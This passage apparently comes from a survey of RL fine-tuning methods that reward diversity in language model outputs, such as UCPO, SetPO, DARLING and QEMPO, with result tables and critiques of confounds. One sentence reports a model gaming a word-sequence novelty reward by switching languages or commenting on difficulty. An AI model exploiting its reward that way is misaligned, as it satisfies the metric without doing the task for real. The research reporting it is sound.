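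They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. One reward combined visual appeal with alignment, meaning how well the image matches the original prompt. The other only required alignment above 0.2. PickScore predicts which images people would prefer:

| Method | Image Vendi score | Alignment | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 8.6 | 0.27 | 21.5 |
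| Original prompts, CADS sampling | 12.9 | 0.26 | 20.9 |
| GRPO, combined reward | 8.8 | 0.24 | 20.9 |
| DARS-GRPO, combined reward | 13.0 | 0.24 | 20.8 |
| GRPO, alignment only | 9.5 | 0.26 | 21.2 |
| DARS-GRPO, alignment only | 20.1 | 0.22 | 20.3 |

With the combined reward, diversity rose by almost half compared with GRPO, with little loss of quality. But CADS, which only changes how the image generator samples, produced practically the same diversity and better alignment without training a model to rewrite prompts. With the alignment-only reward, diversity doubled but both measures of quality fell. The same trade-off appeared across five kernel widths. Alignment fell from 0.26 at the least diverse setting to 0.23 at the most diverse, although Shekhawat and colleagues describe image quality as largely unchanged.

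### Rewarding unlikely proofs

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied theorem proving in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a program can check. They found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs in a group. Those proofs matter most to someone who can make many attempts. Raising a proof's probability by a fifth, from 1 in 512 to 1.2 in 512, increases the chance of finding it in 512 attempts from 63% to 70%. Raising another proof's probability from 50% to 60% makes no practical difference with that many attempts.

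Their unlikeliness reward ranks the G responses in a group by probability, with rank 0 for the most likely, and multiplies the reward of each correct response by

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G.

In a group of 32, the factor is 0.75 for the most likely response and 0.99 for the least likely. This is a much gentler correction than dividing by frequency. Wrong proofs still get zero reward, however unusual they are.

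He and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that could already write some proofs, and tested it on 200 other theorems. GRPO improved results when the model had up to about 16 attempts, but with large numbers of attempts it did worse than the starting model. The unlikeliness reward substantially improved results with large numbers of attempts and slightly worsened them with one or two. It also led to more unique proofs during training.

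However, the runs with the unlikeliness reward also used a KL penalty five times as strong, and the best one made two updates per batch where ordinary GRPO made one. The number of training problems solved within 32 attempts separates these changes:

| Training | Problems solved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, stronger penalty and two updates | 8,008 |
| The same, with the unlikeliness reward | 8,065 |

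The unlikeliness reward accounted for only 57 of the 205 extra problems solved compared with GRPO. He and colleagues also ran GRPO with the stronger penalty as the only change. This prevented the decline at large numbers of attempts but did not substantially improve on the starting model.

### Making correct answers equally likely

Lochab and colleagues argue that the policy should converge to an equal probability for every correct answer, partly because this makes it more robust. Suppose a model uses three methods 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, and a change in conditions makes one of them useless. In the worst case, it loses the most-used method and keeps only 20% of its correct answers. If it used all three equally, it would keep 67% whichever one failed.

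Their method, uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), maximises

log(probability of a correct answer) − τ × KL(uniform ‖ policy),

where the divergence covers correct answers only. In practice, it keeps the total weight on the n correct responses in a group and divides it differently. Each response's share is

(1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/pᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/pⱼ).

If three correct responses have relative probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, GRPO gives each a weight of 1, up to a common factor. With τ = 0.5, UCPO gives them weights of 0.67, 0.83 and 1.5.

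Giving every correct solution equal probability is a strange goal if it applies to whole texts, because long-winded correct solutions far outnumber concise ones. A policy that reached this goal exactly would mostly produce long-winded solutions. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation has the same problem.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. They also tried an objective that directly rewards solving a problem within k attempts. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, the slope is 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and less than a millionth for one it solves 90% of the time. The objective therefore shifts training towards hard problems and almost stops improving reliability on easier ones. It also depends only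 on the total probability of correct answers to a problem, so how that probability is divided among them makes no difference.

The table shows the average percentage of problems solved:

| Model | Attempts | GRPO | Pass@k objective | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1 | 41.8 | 35.1 | 39.7 |
| | 64 | 74.8 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1 | 47.4 | 42.7 | 47.6 |
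| | 64 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 34.1 | 28.8 | 33.9 |
| | 64 | 68.4 | 71.1 | 73.2 |

The pass@k objective lowered the score on a single attempt by 5 to 7 points and raised the score on 64 attempts by at most 3. Researchers with a competing method ran this comparison, so the objective's inventors might have tuned it better. UCPO raised the score on 64 attempts by 3 to 5 points. On a single attempt, it made no net difference for the two larger models and lowered the smallest model's score by 2 points. The largest gain on a single benchmark, 13 points on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-7B, amounts to four problems out of 30.

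UCPO's correct solutions were also more varied. On average, 21.5% of the mathematical expressions in a correct solution appeared in none of the model's other correct solutions to the problem, compared with 18.2% for GRPO. A bonus for high token entropy came close to UCPO on 64 attempts with the two larger models, but it lost more on single attempts and didn't make correct solutions more varied.

### Crediting each response for its effect on the set

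Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, start from the diversity of the whole group. For each response, they compute m, its average similarity to the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The diversity of a set S is then

D(S) = average of −log(1 + m),

and the credit for response i is the difference it makes:

sᵢ = D(all responses) − D(all responses except i).

SetPO adds λ × sᵢ to the ordinary GRPO weight, where λ sets the importance of diversity.

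Suppose three of four bear stories share a plot and have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, while the fourth has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The average similarities are 0.63 for the first three and 0.1 for the fourth, so D for the whole group is −0.39. D would be −0.64 without the fourth story and −0.30 without one of the similar stories. The fourth story therefore gets a credit of +0.25, and each of the similar ones gets −0.09.

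The credit does not depend on a response's quality. If all attempts at a problem are wrong, GRPO gives them zero weight, but SetPO still pushes the policy towards the most unusual mistake, unless the training method skips such problems.

Li and colleagues used SetPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on school mathematics problems. Average single-attempt accuracy over six benchmarks was 52.8%, compared with 47.2% for GRPO. The gain over DAPO, a stronger version of GRPO, was smaller, from 51.7% to 53.8%. They measured diversity on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with groups of seven found at least two different solutions to 415 problems, compared with 351 for GRPO. On those problems it found an average of 3.5 solutions, up from 2.3. SetPO also solved more Countdown problems at both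 temperatures they tried, 0.5 and 1, so a badly chosen temperature is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Multiplying quality by novelty

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply each response's quality by its novelty to get its reward. Their method, DARLING, trains a classifier to decide whether two responses mean essentially the same thing. A response's novelty is the share of the other responses that differ from it. Because the two scores are multiplied, a response with zero quality gets zero reward however novel it is, so unusual mistakes earn no credit.

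If the bear stories that scored 1.0 and 0.9 share a plot and the other two each have a different plot, the first two each have a novelty of 2/3. The four rewards become 0.67, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10, with an average of 0.47. Training now makes the mediocre third story slightly more likely because its reward is above the average, whereas the original scores would make it less likely.

The main experiments trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with win rates on AlpacaEval 2 corrected for length. The last column counts responses to a prompt that differ in meaning. Half of the runs skip GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can magnify tiny, noisy differences between scores:

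| Training | Division by standard deviation | Win rate | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.9% | 5.3 |
| GRPO | Yes | 48.7% | 2.1 |
| GRPO | No | 52.6% | 2.3 |
| Quality × novelty | Yes | 51.6% | 3.4 |
| Quality × novelty (DARLING) | No | 55.2% | 5.5 |

The paper mainly compares the second row with the last, which has a win rate 6.4 points higher. More than half of that gain comes from dropping the division. DARLING's win rate was 2.6 points higher than that of GRPO without the division, and it produced more than twice as many distinct responses. On a set of creative-writing prompts, the two were nearly equal in quality.

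DARLING comes closest to showing that a model can gain diversity without losing quality. Li and colleagues sampled from the GRPO and DARLING models at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and DARLING had the better combination of quality and diversity for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model. But the classifier used in training and the one that counted distinct responses in the test were trained on the same human annotations, so the results probably overstate DARLING's diversity.

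There are also signs that DARLING training can reduce quality. On hard prompts, DARLING's win rate was 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for GRPO, though the margins of error overlap. In a published example, a user asks for one online shop for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it names three different shops in four answers, but adds a long justification every time.

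On competition mathematics, DARLING raised the average single-attempt accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 23.4% to 26.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 128 attempts from 53.4% to 61.0%. The choice of novelty measure mattered. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead, the model learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was, and single-attempt accuracy fell slightly below GRPO's.

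### Maximising entropy with a minimum quality

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, turn the usual problem around. They ask for the policy with the highest entropy among all those whose average reward reaches a set level. The solution is

π(y) ∝ exp(λ r(y)),

where λ is just large enough to meet the minimum. If the bear stories must average 0.9, the probabilities are 52%, 37%, 9% and 2%. The minimum applies to the average, so even the bad story remains possible. The reference model has dropped out, which leaves the reward as the only protection against garbled text.

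A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits the divergence from the reference model. Pan and colleagues present it as distinct from Soft Preference Learning, but the two losses are algebraically the same for training on stored pairs. Pan and colleagues' main setting is α = 0.014 and β = 0.01 in the notation of Slocum and colleagues, and the first version, QEMPO, corresponds to β = 0. Differences between these methods in the paper's results must therefore come from their settings. Because λ is chosen in advance, the training doesn't enforce the minimum quality.

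Pan and colleagues trained four Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. QEMPO raised the average of three diversity scores by 1.2 to 2.5 points over their RLHF baseline, which scored about 37 to 42. GPT-4o's quality ratings rose by 0.02 to 0.24 points. The diversity gains are small, with no visible loss of quality. However, the baseline used a single weak penalty, β = 0.01, and the main text includes no test of whether a larger β or a higher temperature would have done as well. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Soft Preference Learning was more diverse than QEMPO (40.8 against 38.7), but its quality ratings were slightly lower.

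When Pan and colleagues applied the method to mathematics with fresh responses, entropy rose too far and the reward dropped sharply, so they had to restrict the entropy term to correct answers. The trained model then did about as well as the baseline when given one attempt at a problem, and better when given many.

### When diversity costs quality

In principle, varying the responses lowers the average reward unless they all have equal rewards. With graded scores, a policy that always writes the best bear story averages 1.0, while one that samples stories in proportion to their scores averages 0.83.

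Measured quality can still rise, for two reasons. The reward model is imperfect, so a policy optimized less closely for its highest scores may get better ratings from other judges. Varied attempts also make training more likely to find a correct solution to a hard problem. This exploration could explain why SetPO and DARLING improved single-attempt results in mathematics, although neither experiment isolates its effect.

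A fair comparison also has to account for temperature, which users can raise to trade quality for diversity without retraining. If a new method does worse than GRPO with one attempt but better with 64, raising GRPO's temperature might have the same effect. UCPO's main results don't rule this out for the smallest model.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization*, offer a better test. Their method, SGRPO, draws several sets of molecules or proteins for the same task, rewards the more diverse sets, and credits individual members by how much they contribute, much like SetPO. They then sampled from every trained model at 10 or 12 settings, from cautious to very random. With quality and diversity each scaled from 0 to 1, they measured how close each model came to scoring 1 on both:

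| Model | Distance, general small molecules | Distance, molecules for a given protein |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.272 | 0.464 |
| GRPO | 0.268 | 0.746 |
| GRPO on varied batches | 0.258 | 0.676 |
| SGRPO | 0.255 | 0.380 |

SGRPO was about level with a simpler method that trains on varied batches when generating general small molecules, but clearly better when designing molecules to bind to a given protein. In the protein-binding task, GRPO, which trains on quality alone, ended up much further from the ideal than the model it started from, so adjusting the starting model's sampling settings gave a better balance than GRPO did.
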